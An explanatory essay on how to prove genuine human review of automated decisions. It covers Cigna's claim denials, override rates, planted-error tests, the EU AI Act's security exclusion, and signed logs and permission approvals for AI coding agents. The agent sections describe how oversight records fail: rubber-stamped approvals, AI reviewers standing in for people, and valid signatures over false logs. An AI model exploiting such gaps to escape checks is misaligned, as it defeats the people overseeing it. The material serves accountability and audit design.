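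The number of denials per doctor gives a check on review times that doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure. According to a company spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had about 9.5 seconds for each. Cigna's dashboards from the same period listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the advance approval that insurers require for expensive treatment, according to a ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' organisation. Prior authorisations are more complicated, so the comparison is rough, but at four minutes each her denials would have taken more than 8,000 hours.

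The same medical director signed the letter refusing to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test. The signature is evidence that she responded to the software's result, but her monthly total makes it very unlikely that she examined his file. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. That reason suggests that somebody looked at his records this time, although it was a poor reason to refuse a test that had just found the deficiency. An independent reviewer later decided the test was necessary, and Cigna paid.

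### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that had helped it pay doctors faster. A fact sheet on Cigna's website says that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D tests and chemical peels, which Cigna pays for only with certain diagnoses. The software approves 94% of these claims automatically, and the denials make up less than 1% of all claims Cigna receives.

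Cigna adds that nobody goes without care, because the review happens after treatment. Most patients pay nothing extra, since doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused payment. The treating doctor can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code, appeal, or discuss it with a medical director. Cigna also denies that PxDx involves algorithms or artificial intelligence, and compares it to the process the government uses for Medicare, public insurance mainly for older people. Cigna says that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

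Most of these points concern how much harm a denial does, and they could all be true even if no doctor read the files. The software approved the 94% of claims without a doctor, so that figure isn't evidence of independent review. The rate at which medical directors refused to sign denials proposed by the software would be more useful, but neither Cigna nor ProPublica gives it. In a PBS interview, ProPublica reporter Maya Miller accepted that the software approves matching claims, but said that the story was about the claims it denies. ProPublica also disputes the comparison with Medicare, whose system blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject claims on medical grounds.

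Cigna disputed the review time more directly in court, calling the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) but not offering another. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied the paragraph that contains the figure.

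Cigna's best argument is that the task was very small. According to the company, more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test. Checking whether a code is on that list takes no medical judgement, and software probably does it more reliably than a tired doctor. This is a reasonable defence of the denials, since Cigna may not have owed the money, but it does little to support the claim that a doctor reviewed them.

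Appeals might reveal which denials were wrong, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica reported that a member of Congress, in a letter to Cigna, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for denials of prior authorisation. Even if the same rate applied to PxDx, it would cover only people who appealed, who probably had better cases than those who just paid the bill.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

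In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in California, arguing that their health plans had promised them a decision by a medical director. They alleged that Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. At this stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true, and it made no finding on whether they were. On that assumption, it held that Cigna could not read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

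The court dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits, but let some of them argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Patients may therefore have a case about the missing review even if they can't show that Cigna should have paid.

Three of the six patients lost much of their case because records were missing. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients replied that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence for this, and the court accepted that the process had not been used on their claims. A missing record is persuasive evidence that a process was not used when the organisation always creates one, but outsiders usually have to take the organisation's word that it does.

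One more patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, reports that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the case can go ahead as a class action, and the trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case in Connecticut shares much of the evidence. As of that filing, no court had decided how long the doctors really took.

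Even if Cigna had run PxDx in Europe, the AI Act would probably not have required it to keep logs of these reviews. Like Uber's fraud software, PxDx may not count as AI, and Annex III covers health insurance systems only when they are used for risk assessment and pricing.

### When reviewers know about the clock

Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, so they had no obvious reason to make their reviews look slow. Managers used these counts to track productivity, and they later became evidence against the company. An employer that sets a minimum review time gives its reviewers a reason to make their reviews look slower.

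Suppose the company in the hiring example requires recruiters to keep each CV open for at least 30 seconds. HR-07 could open ten CVs in separate browser tabs, wait half a minute and then confirm all ten rejections. The log would show at least five minutes of review, although little more than half a minute had passed. An auditor could catch this by checking whether the recorded reviews overlap, or whether a recruiter's review times add up to more than her working day.

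The spread of review times can also reveal a reviewer who is just waiting for a set time to pass. If HR-07's reviews used to last anywhere from five seconds to four minutes and now nearly all last 31 or 32 seconds, she has probably changed how long she waits without changing how she reads. Short reviews are sometimes legitimate, for example when an applicant has sent the same CV twice.

If a company disabled the "Confirm" button for the first 30 seconds, a few recruiters might read the CV while they waited, but the log would become less useful. Every entry would show at least 30 seconds, so the company could no longer tell which recruiters would otherwise have clicked after six. The company would learn more by leaving the button enabled, not announcing a threshold, and asking recruiters to explain a few of their shortest reviews on the same day.

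### The 95% figure from VioGén

Overrides can seem better evidence than review times, because a reviewer who changes a result has at least departed from the software's suggestion. Spain's VioGén system is often cited as an example of how rare overrides are. Police have used it since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. A statistical formula turns the answers to a questionnaire into a risk level, which guides how much protection she gets, starting with occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels. Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater.

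Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, states in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that the risk level "remains unaltered 95% of the time", and concluded that officers were handing the decision to the system. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) repeats the figure and argues that human oversight had become a formality.

The 95% figure is much older than either work. Eticas took it from a 2014 study, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also dates it to 2014. Spain reformed the system in 2025, so the figure can't show how officers use the current version. Eticas describes it once as a share of cases and once as a share of officers, which are different measures. If officers changed 5% of the levels, each officer might have changed one in 20, or a few officers might have made all the changes.

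A count of overrides also doesn't show why officers agreed. They may often agree with the result because their own judgement already went into the questionnaire. An officer might think the risk level was too low but hesitate to raise it, because the highest level means 24-hour police protection, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. And if officers can only raise the level, one who thinks it is too high leaves the same record as one who agrees.

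The AI Incident Database reproduces Eticas's observation that officers raise the level even less often when they feel overworked. A fall in overrides on busy days would suggest that officers were checking less carefully, since the formula is no more accurate on those days. An auditor could use dated logs to test this by comparing override rates on busy and quiet days, without knowing which risk levels were right.

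It is harder to establish whether officers should have changed more of the levels. Sanz Gallardo cites an analysis in which 55 of 247 women killed after a police assessment had received a low or negligible risk level. These deaths show that some levels were badly wrong, but not how many of the nearly three million assessments were wrong, or whether officers changing more levels would have corrected the mistaken ones. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star, notes that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system works.

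### Reasons only for rejections

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next in a migrant's case. In a statement quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection authority, the Home Office says staff can accept or reject each recommendation. It has no targets for either, and says IPIC does not make automated decisions.

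UK immigration officials using the IPIC tool reportedly have to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and another tool in August 2025 (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). In an earlier article, it argued that officials with heavy caseloads might approve recommendations because that is less work than looking at them critically. It also found that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

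This design produces useful records of disagreement. If an official rejects a recommendation because the migrant has a pending appeal, a supervisor can check whether that is true. If the official accepts a recommendation, the supervisor can see only that the official clicked to accept it. The records therefore contain the least information about acceptances, where automation bias would cause harm. Officials may also reject fewer recommendations to avoid filling in the form, so a low rejection rate could partly reflect that reluctance.

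The Home Office could ask officials for a reason in a random 5% of all cases, whether they accepted or rejected the recommendation, instead of for every acceptance. It would tell them that a case had been selected only after they had decided it. Officials could then not avoid giving a reason by accepting the recommendation.

### Why a 1% override rate can mean opposite things

Suppose reviewers change 1% of a system's outputs. The rate depends on how often the system is wrong, what share of the wrong outputs reviewers change, and what share of the correct outputs they change by mistake. If these shares are *e*, *h* and *f*, then

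override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The log gives only the number on the left, and very different values on the right can produce the same number. The table shows three reviewers who each change ten of 1,000 outputs. It assumes that changing a wrong output corrects it.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs from the system | Wrong outputs changed | Correct outputs changed | Wrong outputs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
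| Checks every output of a system that is right 99% of the time | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Notices only the most obvious errors of a system that is right 90% of the time | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Changes outputs of the same system at random to look busy | 100 | 1 | 9 | 99 |

A manager who demanded more overrides would get more of the third kind of review. The 5% override rate at VioGén is ambiguous in the same way, as are the high rejection rates in air passenger screening. An override rate of zero over thousands of outputs is more informative, because almost no system is that accurate, but it still doesn't show which outputs the reviewer failed to read.

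To interpret the override rate, the organisation needs to know the correct answer for at least some outputs. It could have experts re-examine a random sample to estimate how often the system is wrong. But if only ten outputs in 1,000 are wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about two errors, too few to show how often reviewers catch errors.

### Planted errors

Airports have a similar problem when they test baggage screeners, who may go years without seeing a real bomb. Many use a method called threat image projection, in which software inserts a false image of a gun, knife or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. The software records whether the screener stops the bag and, if she does, shows a message that the threat was false. The airport can then measure her catch rate without waiting for a real attack.

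The company in the hiring example could do the same with invented applicants. It might write 50 CVs that clearly meet the job's requirements, attach a low score and a suggestion to reject, and mix them into HR-07's queue over several months. Suppose she stops 45 of the 50 rejections. Her catch rate is 90%, but 50 is a small number, so luck could have raised or lowered it. One common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

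(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.9, *n* = 50, and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the result is about 79% to 96%. If she had caught 18 of only 20 planted CVs, the interval would be about 70% to 97%, and with 450 of 500 it would be about 87% to 92%. A company that wants to compare individual recruiters therefore needs many more planted errors than one that wants a single figure for the whole team.

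The catch rate also makes the override rate easier to interpret. If HR-07 changes 1% of the real outputs, catches 90% of the errors and rarely changes correct outputs, about 1.1% of the outputs are wrong (1% ÷ 0.9), including about 0.1% that she misses. If she catches only 10% of the errors, the same override rate means that about 10% of the outputs are wrong, including about 9% that she misses.

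This result is better evidence that HR-07 examined the CVs than anything in the ordinary log. She can't tell the planted CVs from real ones without reading them, so to catch 45 of 50 she must have looked at most of them, and presumably at a similar share of the real ones. The result is also some evidence of independent judgement, because she rejected the software's suggestion each time she caught one.

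The result depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If the invented applicants are all obviously qualified, HR-07 may catch the errors by glancing at job titles and still miss a real applicant whose accounting qualification is in a sidebar. The company could reduce this problem by copying errors the software has made. It should also plant some correct rejections, because otherwise a recruiter could catch every planted error by reversing every rejection.

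Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert, since the face-recognition studies suggested that people miss errors more often when errors are rare. The measured catch rate would then apply only while the company kept planting them. Recruiters may resent a secret test, so the company should tell them that it plants errors, but not which CVs are planted, and agree how managers may use the results.

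A planted error that a reviewer misses must not affect a real person. This is easy with invented job applicants, but giving a real woman a falsely low risk level in VioGén to see whether an officer noticed would be reckless. Police could use altered copies of closed cases in a training queue, although officers who knew they were training would probably be more careful. The log should also mark each planted item in a field that reviewers can't see, or an investigator might later count it as a real decision.

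The applicant behind CV-3187 could still reasonably object that, according to the log, HR-07 had their result open for only six seconds. If HR-07 caught nine out of ten planted errors over a year, it would be more likely that she had read any particular CV, but the six seconds are better evidence about this application than her average.

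## Signed records of AI agents' work

The six seconds in the log for CV-3187 are good evidence only if nobody has edited the log since. The employer stores the log and may lose a lawsuit because of it, so the applicant has reason to ask how she can tell whether it was changed. Cryptography can partly solve this problem, and several proposals from 2026 apply it to AI agents, which can take thousands of steps on a single task.

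### What hashes and signatures establish

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If the employer had emailed the applicant the log's hash on the day of her rejection, she could later recalculate it from the employer's copy. The two hashes would differ if someone had changed the time of the click from 10:31:46 to 10:37:46.

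A hash chain links the entries of a log. When the software adds entry number *j*, it calculates

*h*ⱼ = H(*h*ⱼ₋₁, entry *j*)

where H is the hash function and *h*ⱼ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry, and a change to entry 40 makes the hashes from number 40 onwards wrong. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, use such a chain so that a person can check all earlier entries by authenticating a single hash.

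A hash chain can reveal tampering only if someone outside the company holds one of the hashes. Otherwise, whoever controls the whole log could alter it and recalculate the chain. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents on personal computers and acknowledges a similar limit, that its guarantees don't cover someone with full control of the machine.

A digital signature links a record to whoever signed it. In the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, the signatory has a private key, which must stay secret, and a matching public key. The signatory uses the private key to create a signature, usually from the record's hash, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since.

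Neither method shows that the record is true or complete. If the hiring software logs the wrong user ID, the signed entry will contain that mistake, and if the software never logs a click, there will be no entry to hash. Schneier and Kelsey write that cryptography can help others detect that entries were deleted but can't prevent the deletion. It also can't protect entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

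### How Agentic Process Evidence works

*Agentic process evidence* applies these methods to code that AI agents write. Its authors, Yuval Kainan and Carmit Hershman, work for the software vendor JFrog, and their example stores the logs in a JFrog product. The paper specifies a format and describes the components, but does not report running the system.

Programmers save changes to a program in units called commits. A commit names an author but does not show which agent wrote the code, which tools it used or whether a person checked the result. The paper's solution is to attach a signed statement to each commit.

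While the agent works, software connected to it writes a log of each session. The log must contain a session ID, the name and version of the program the agent runs in, and at least one event with its own ID, type and time. The name of the AI model is optional. A full log also contains the developer's instructions, the agent's replies and its use of tools.

After the developer commits the code, the software creates and signs a statement that identifies the commit and each session log by its hash. If anyone later edits a log, its hash will no longer match the statement, and any edit to the statement will make the signature check fail. Before the code goes into use, another program checks the signature and the hashes and applies the company's rules. It blocks the code if the statement is missing.

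The table lists the statement's main fields and their values in the paper's example, in which an agent limits how many requests an ordering service accepts.

| Field | Mandatory in the general format? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and its hash | Yes | Commit bf02510 |
| Result | Yes | COMPLETED |
| Owner, the accountable person | Yes | ada@myorg.com |
| Start and end | Yes | 08:51:02 and 09:10:44 |
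| Session logs | No | Three logs |
| Reviewers | No | ada@myorg.com |

The reviewers field is mandatory when a developer works alongside the agent, as in this example. When the agent works alone, the field is empty, so the company can see at once that nobody has recorded a review. The company can also set its rules to block any commit without a reviewer.

In the example, Ada is both the owner and the reviewer. This may be acceptable, since she is overseeing the agent's work rather than her own, and the AI Act doesn't generally require an overseer to be independent of the person accountable for the result. But the second field then adds little information. A company that wanted a second opinion could require the two names to differ, which software can easily check.

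### Ada's review and the six claims

In the example, the software signs the statement, not Ada. The signature is evidence that this software named Ada as the reviewer, not that she confirmed it. If Ada had signed with a key that only she held, she could hardly deny later that she had responded, but she could still have signed without reading the code.

| Claim | What the signed example shows |
|---|---|
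| The company assigned an overseer | It names Ada as owner and reviewer, but not who assigned her or what training she had |
| She was able to change the result | Plausible, since she was working in her own code editor, but no field records it |
| The system showed her the output | The agent sent a reply describing the change; no entry shows that she opened the code |
| She responded to it | Weakly supported; the reviewers field has no time or verdict, and the agent may have made the commit for her |
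| She examined the material behind it | Not shown |
| She reached an independent judgement | Not shown |

The session logs could be better evidence than the reviewers field that a person examined the agent's work. If Ada had told the agent that its limit wrongly blocked repeat customers, her message would be in the log, and she could hardly have written it without looking at the code or testing it. The one log printed in full contains only her first instruction. The recorded times show that less than 20 minutes passed between that instruction and the commit, so any review before the commit took less time than that.

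The printed log also shows how an unaltered record can be false. In it, the agent replies that it has added the limit in a new file, but the hash recorded for that file is the one that SHA-256, a common hash function, gives for an empty file. The hash is presumably a placeholder, since the example is invented. Still, a signature covering this log would be valid, and a program that checked only the signature and the log's own hash would accept the code.

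JFrog's design also includes an AI checker that reads the session logs, compares them with the company's guidelines and produces a signed verdict. In the example, it takes 15 seconds to judge all three sessions "ALIGNED". The checker is meant to direct people to the cases that need their attention, which is sensible, but a commit can therefore have a signed check that no person took part in.

### When a stranger can verify the record

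*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, makes a broader case for signatures. It is a community post, not the Commission's view, and its author promotes an open tool called Vaara for this purpose. The post argues that a longer log doesn't help a reader who distrusts the organisation that wrote it, but that a record is evidence if a stranger can recompute it.

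The post proposes a signed receipt for each action, in a published format that anyone can check with independently written software. The receipts are numbered, so anyone with receipts 0 and 2 can tell that receipt 1 is missing.

This argument holds when the dispute is about tampering. If the log were signed and an outsider held its hash, the applicant behind CV-3187 would not have to take the employer's word that the six seconds were the original entry. The signature and hash would also protect an honest employer against the accusation that it had altered its records in its own favor before the trial.

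But the post goes too far in suggesting that a record is worthless as evidence if only its author can vouch for it. Reporters used Cigna's own spreadsheets as evidence against the company, and the spreadsheets were persuasive partly because a company has little reason to invent figures that embarrass it. The post also reads Article 12 as calling for records that outsiders can verify, although it accepts that the text doesn't say so. Article 12 requires automatic recording and doesn't mention signatures.

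The numbering also can't reveal an action that never received a number, though it does reveal a lost receipt. And a stranger can recompute the hash of an entry that names Ada as the reviewer, but that doesn't show whether Ada read the code.

#### A second record from someone else

Comparing an agent's log with a record that the agent's software did not write can reveal missing or false entries. *Hearsay* (2026) proposes a separate ledger of everything that passes between the agent's software and the AI model. Actions that appear only in the ledger were left out of the agent's log, and actions that appear only in the log were invented or rewritten. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it, so that the evidence doesn't depend on the organisation running the agent.

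Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies this idea to human approval. In an invented case, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao first restates this precisely enough to check: for every email with an attachment sent in March, a signed-in person approved that recipient and that file beforehand. An auditor then compares the agent's log with records from the server that issues approvals and from the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

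For one email, all three records match. A user approved the recipient and the file at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered that file to that recipient at 10:02:15. For a second email, the agent's log contains a confirmation in the chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval. If the server's records are complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim, even though somebody apparently clicked "yes". For a third email, the server's records are lost, and Zhao would have the auditor answer "undecidable" rather than assume there was an approval.

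An approval tied to a particular recipient and file is much better evidence of a response than a name in a reviewers field. It also links a person's authority to a particular action, as Janssen's criterion requires. As Zhao acknowledges, it does not show what the user understood when approving the email.

A second record is also harder to obtain for a review than for an action. The mail gateway handles the email, so it can provide a second record that the agent sent it. But normally no outside party is present when Ada reads code or a recruiter reads a CV. The Uber driver whose interview persuaded the Amsterdam court was an exception, because he took part in the review.

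### How often people approve agents' requests

Many agents ask for permission before a risky step, such as deleting files. Each approval creates an entry with a time, an action and the word "approved", which a company might present as proof of oversight. Figures from two developers suggest that such entries are weak evidence that anyone examined the action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone, like an override rate, doesn't show how carefully people review the requests.

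Anthropic also ran what amounts to a planted-error test. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, that users approve 97% of all requests, and that they catch dangerous ones as rarely as the testers did. The log then contains 9,700 approvals, of which about 86 are for dangerous commands. The share of dangerous requests falls only from 1% before review to about 0.9% among those approved.

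The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another approach, but they still had to read at least part of it. An employer that wants useful evidence of oversight might therefore do better to ask its staff a few substantial questions than hundreds of small ones.

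A reviewer can check one step carefully and still miss a problem in an earlier one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that a reviewer facing "a wall of context under time pressure" may just rubber-stamp the request. It gives the example of an agent that reads customer and financial data and then emails a report outside the company. If the request shows only the email, the reviewer may not know what data went into the report. The log would need to record which earlier steps the reviewer could see.

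#### Approvals that no person gave

An approval in a log may have come from an AI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a second AI agent decides on requests that would otherwise go to the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven, and work stopped for human input in only three cases. A log of the 713 approvals would contain no human review, even if it were correctly signed. To show human oversight, a log has to identify whether a person, an AI reviewer or a standing rule gave each approval.

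According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission requests switched off, so some sessions have no approvals to log. Users may still be watching the agent in these sessions. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, experienced users let the agent run without individual approvals more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. A log that recorded only approvals would miss those interruptions, which are better evidence than approvals that a person could and did change what the agent was doing.

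### When the Act's high-risk duties apply to an agent

Most of these examples concern coding agents. The Act classifies an agent by what it is for, so acting on its own isn't enough to make it high-risk. Ada's agent edits an ordering service, which isn't one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. If it wrote code for hiring software, that software would be high-risk, but as *Agentic process evidence* notes, the duties would not automatically extend to the agent.

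An agent that itself ranked job applicants would generally be high-risk, as would one that served as a safety component in a medical device covered by Annex I. In another of JFrog's examples, a customer service agent refuses a refund after 17 seconds without a human reviewer. Annex III does not list refund decisions, so the Act's high-risk rules would not require oversight or a log. If a bank used a similar agent to assess whether people could repay a loan, the rules would generally require both. But Article 12 would not require the bank to sign the agent's log or give an outsider a hash to check it against.

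## The exclusion of military and national security uses

Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national security uses from the AI Act. Unlike a bank that uses an AI agent to assess borrowers, an army that uses one to choose targets will not have to keep the agent's logs. The Act therefore requires neither logs nor human oversight for some of the decisions in which a mistake is most serious.

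### What Article 2(3) leaves out

Mishcon's *Article 2*, a law firm's copy of the text, contains the exclusion. The Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law, and it does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion extends to systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for these purposes. An example would be a list of targets that an American system sends to a European army.

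The word "exclusively" matters both when a provider sells a system and when somebody uses it. A company that sells face-matching software only to armies has no duties under the Act. If it also sells the software to police forces, it must build in the Act's required logging and oversight functions. If police use a system to search for a man who planted a bomb, partly to prosecute him and partly to prevent another attack, the search is not exclusively for national security, so on a plain reading the Act covers it.

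Recital 24 explains the exclusion, but its opening sentence omits the word "exclusively" (text in Mishcon's *Recital 24*). A government could cite this omission to argue that mixed uses are exempt too, but a recital can't widen an exception that the article limits.

The exclusion depends on the purpose for which an AI system is used, "regardless of the type of entity" using it. The Act does not cover a private contractor that analyses drone footage for an army. Denmark's domestic intelligence service is part of the police, but the Act would not cover its hunt for foreign spies, even though it would cover the work of burglary detectives in the same organisation. If an intelligence service uses a system to look for a burglar at the request of the police, the Act should apply because the purpose is law enforcement.

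Under Recital 24, the Act also applies to a military system if someone uses it for policing, public security or humanitarian work, even temporarily, and whoever uses it that way must make sure that it complies. The recital's last sentence, which DATUREX reproduces, excludes a system sold for civilian or police purposes from the Act when someone uses it for military or national security purposes, with or without modifying it. The same copy of a program could therefore move in and out of the Act's scope as its use changes.

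### One face-matching system, three users

Suppose that in 2028 a company launches a face-matching system and sells it to a police force, an intelligence service and an army in the same EU country. The police use it to identify a burglar from a camera image. The intelligence service looks for a suspected foreign spy. An army unit deployed abroad checks whether a man in drone footage belongs to the armed group it is fighting.

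| | Police force | Intelligence service | Army unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Act cover this use? | Yes | No | No |
| The four minimum log items | The system must be able to record them | The function exists, but the Act does not make the service use it | As for the intelligence service |
| Keeping the logs | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | No duty under the Act | No duty under the Act |
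| Two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Yes, unless national or EU law exempts the police | No duty under the Act | No duty under the Act |
| Other sources of duties | Data protection and criminal procedure law | National intelligence law and human rights law | Law of armed conflict and military orders |

When a provider sells the same software to the police, an intelligence service and the army, all three get software that can record the reviewers' names, because the sale to the police brings it under the Act. The intelligence service and the army may switch that function off, so their own rules determine whether they have any record of a review.

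The log may not show whether a search was for law enforcement or national security, because the four items that Article 12(3) requires do not include the search's purpose. Some police forces do both kinds of work, so a search for a burglar and a search for a spy could leave the same kind of entry, with no reviewer named in either. By Janssen's criterion, nobody could tell from the log whether the Act had required a second person to verify the result. A field for the purpose would help, although the officer filling it in would have a reason to choose the purpose with fewer duties.

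If the army unit comes home and helps the police look for looters after a flood, it is doing law enforcement, so the Act applies for as long as that work lasts. The soldiers then need two confirmations before they stop anyone, unless the law exempts them. With this product, the unit could switch the logging back on. A system built only for armies might have no logging function, and the unit could hardly add one quickly.

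The law is less clear if the intelligence service finds its suspected spy and passes his name to the police, who arrest him. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on an unconfirmed match, but the deployer here is the intelligence service, whose search is outside the Act. The police could argue that they had only received a tip. If they ran the photo through their own system before the arrest, the two-person check would apply to that search.

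### The legislators' reasons and the objections

Recital 24 bases the exclusion partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. For military uses, it adds that defence policy is subject to public international law, "the more appropriate legal framework". For national security uses, it also cites the operational needs of national security activities and the national rules that already govern them.

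The argument from international law fits the army unit much better than the intelligence service. The law of armed conflict applies to the unit's fight against the armed group, but not to a search for a spy at home in peacetime. Without the AI Act, such a search falls mostly under national law, which can be strict or very loose.

Secrecy is a more practical reason for the exclusion. The intelligence service's log would list the people the service was looking for, and a civilian market surveillance authority may have no staff with the clearance to read it. This limits who should see the log, but the service could still keep one for a security-cleared inspector or a parliamentary committee to check.

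Digital rights groups, including EDRi and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, opposed a blanket exemption during the negotiations. Their main objection was that "national security" can be interpreted broadly. The Act does not define the term, so a government might apply it to the surveillance of protesters or migrants and so avoid the rules on biometric identification.

*The AI Act National Security Exception*, a December 2024 post by Vogiatzoglou, describes how hard it is to separate national security from public security. The AI Act covers a search for public security but not one exclusively for national security. A large demonstration outside a parliament could plausibly be a matter of either, and the organisation that wants to run the search will usually be the first to decide which.

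### What the EU Court has held about national security

The EU Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a national security purpose alone does not exempt a government measure from EU law. The leading case, *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), from October 2020, concerned a French law that required telephone and internet companies to keep data about the time, place and participants of all their customers' communications. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply because the purpose was national security. The Court rejected that argument, while accepting that member states define their own essential security interests.

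Vogiatzoglou explains that EU rules apply where a national measure imposes obligations on the private sector in a field that EU law touches, but not where the state acts without involving any private actor. EU rules would therefore apply to a law that made football stadiums scan their visitors and report matches to the intelligence service, but not to an intelligence service that compares its own camera images with its own database.

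Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, because it also excludes the stadium's use if the purpose is exclusively national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Verfassungsblog's summary of Vogiatzoglou's post, says that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could bring the Act back into line.

That may be too strong. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court was interpreting a privacy directive that already regulated the companies. The judgment suggests that Article 4(2) would have allowed lawmakers to regulate the stadium, but they could still choose not to. A court could hardly find a logging duty in an Act that expressly excludes the use. The judgment still weakens the lawmakers' first reason, since the treaty didn't oblige them to exempt private companies. The stadium would also have to comply with the GDPR, including its limits on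 solely automated decisions.

The case law also puts some limits on how broadly a government can define national security. The Court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. In Case C-140/20, which arose from a murder in Ireland, it refused in 2022 to treat even particularly serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security. A government therefore could not plausibly exempt the burglary search by calling it a national security matter.

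Terrorism cases remain hard to classify because terrorism is both a crime and a threat to the state. The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a search should stay within the Act when police also want to prosecute the suspect. But someone has to discover that the search had two purposes, and the log may not record either of them.

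The 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net* also requires human review. The Court allowed France, when facing a serious threat, to have companies run an automated analysis of all their customers' data. Because such an analysis makes mistakes, a person must re-examine each positive result before the state takes any measure against an individual. The air passenger judgment requires much the same. Both rulings make it harder to argue that security work is incompatible with a duty of human review, though *La Quadrature du Net* does not specify what the reviewer must record.

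### What still calls for records of human control

The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU country and has no general exemption for intelligence services. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the bulk interception of communications, the European Court of Human Rights held that the services should keep detailed records at each stage, including when analysts examine messages, so that an independent authority can supervise the services. The intelligence service in the example might have to meet a similar standard for face matching, but the Court has not decided that, and unlike Article 12(3), the judgment doesn't specify which fields to record.

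For armies, the main source of the relevant rules is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. This duty to check applies to each attack, which is more than Article 14 of the AI Act requires for most systems. But the protocol does not require them to record the check. An army that verified a target carefully and wrote nothing down would have met this duty, though it might struggle to prove this to a war crimes investigator.

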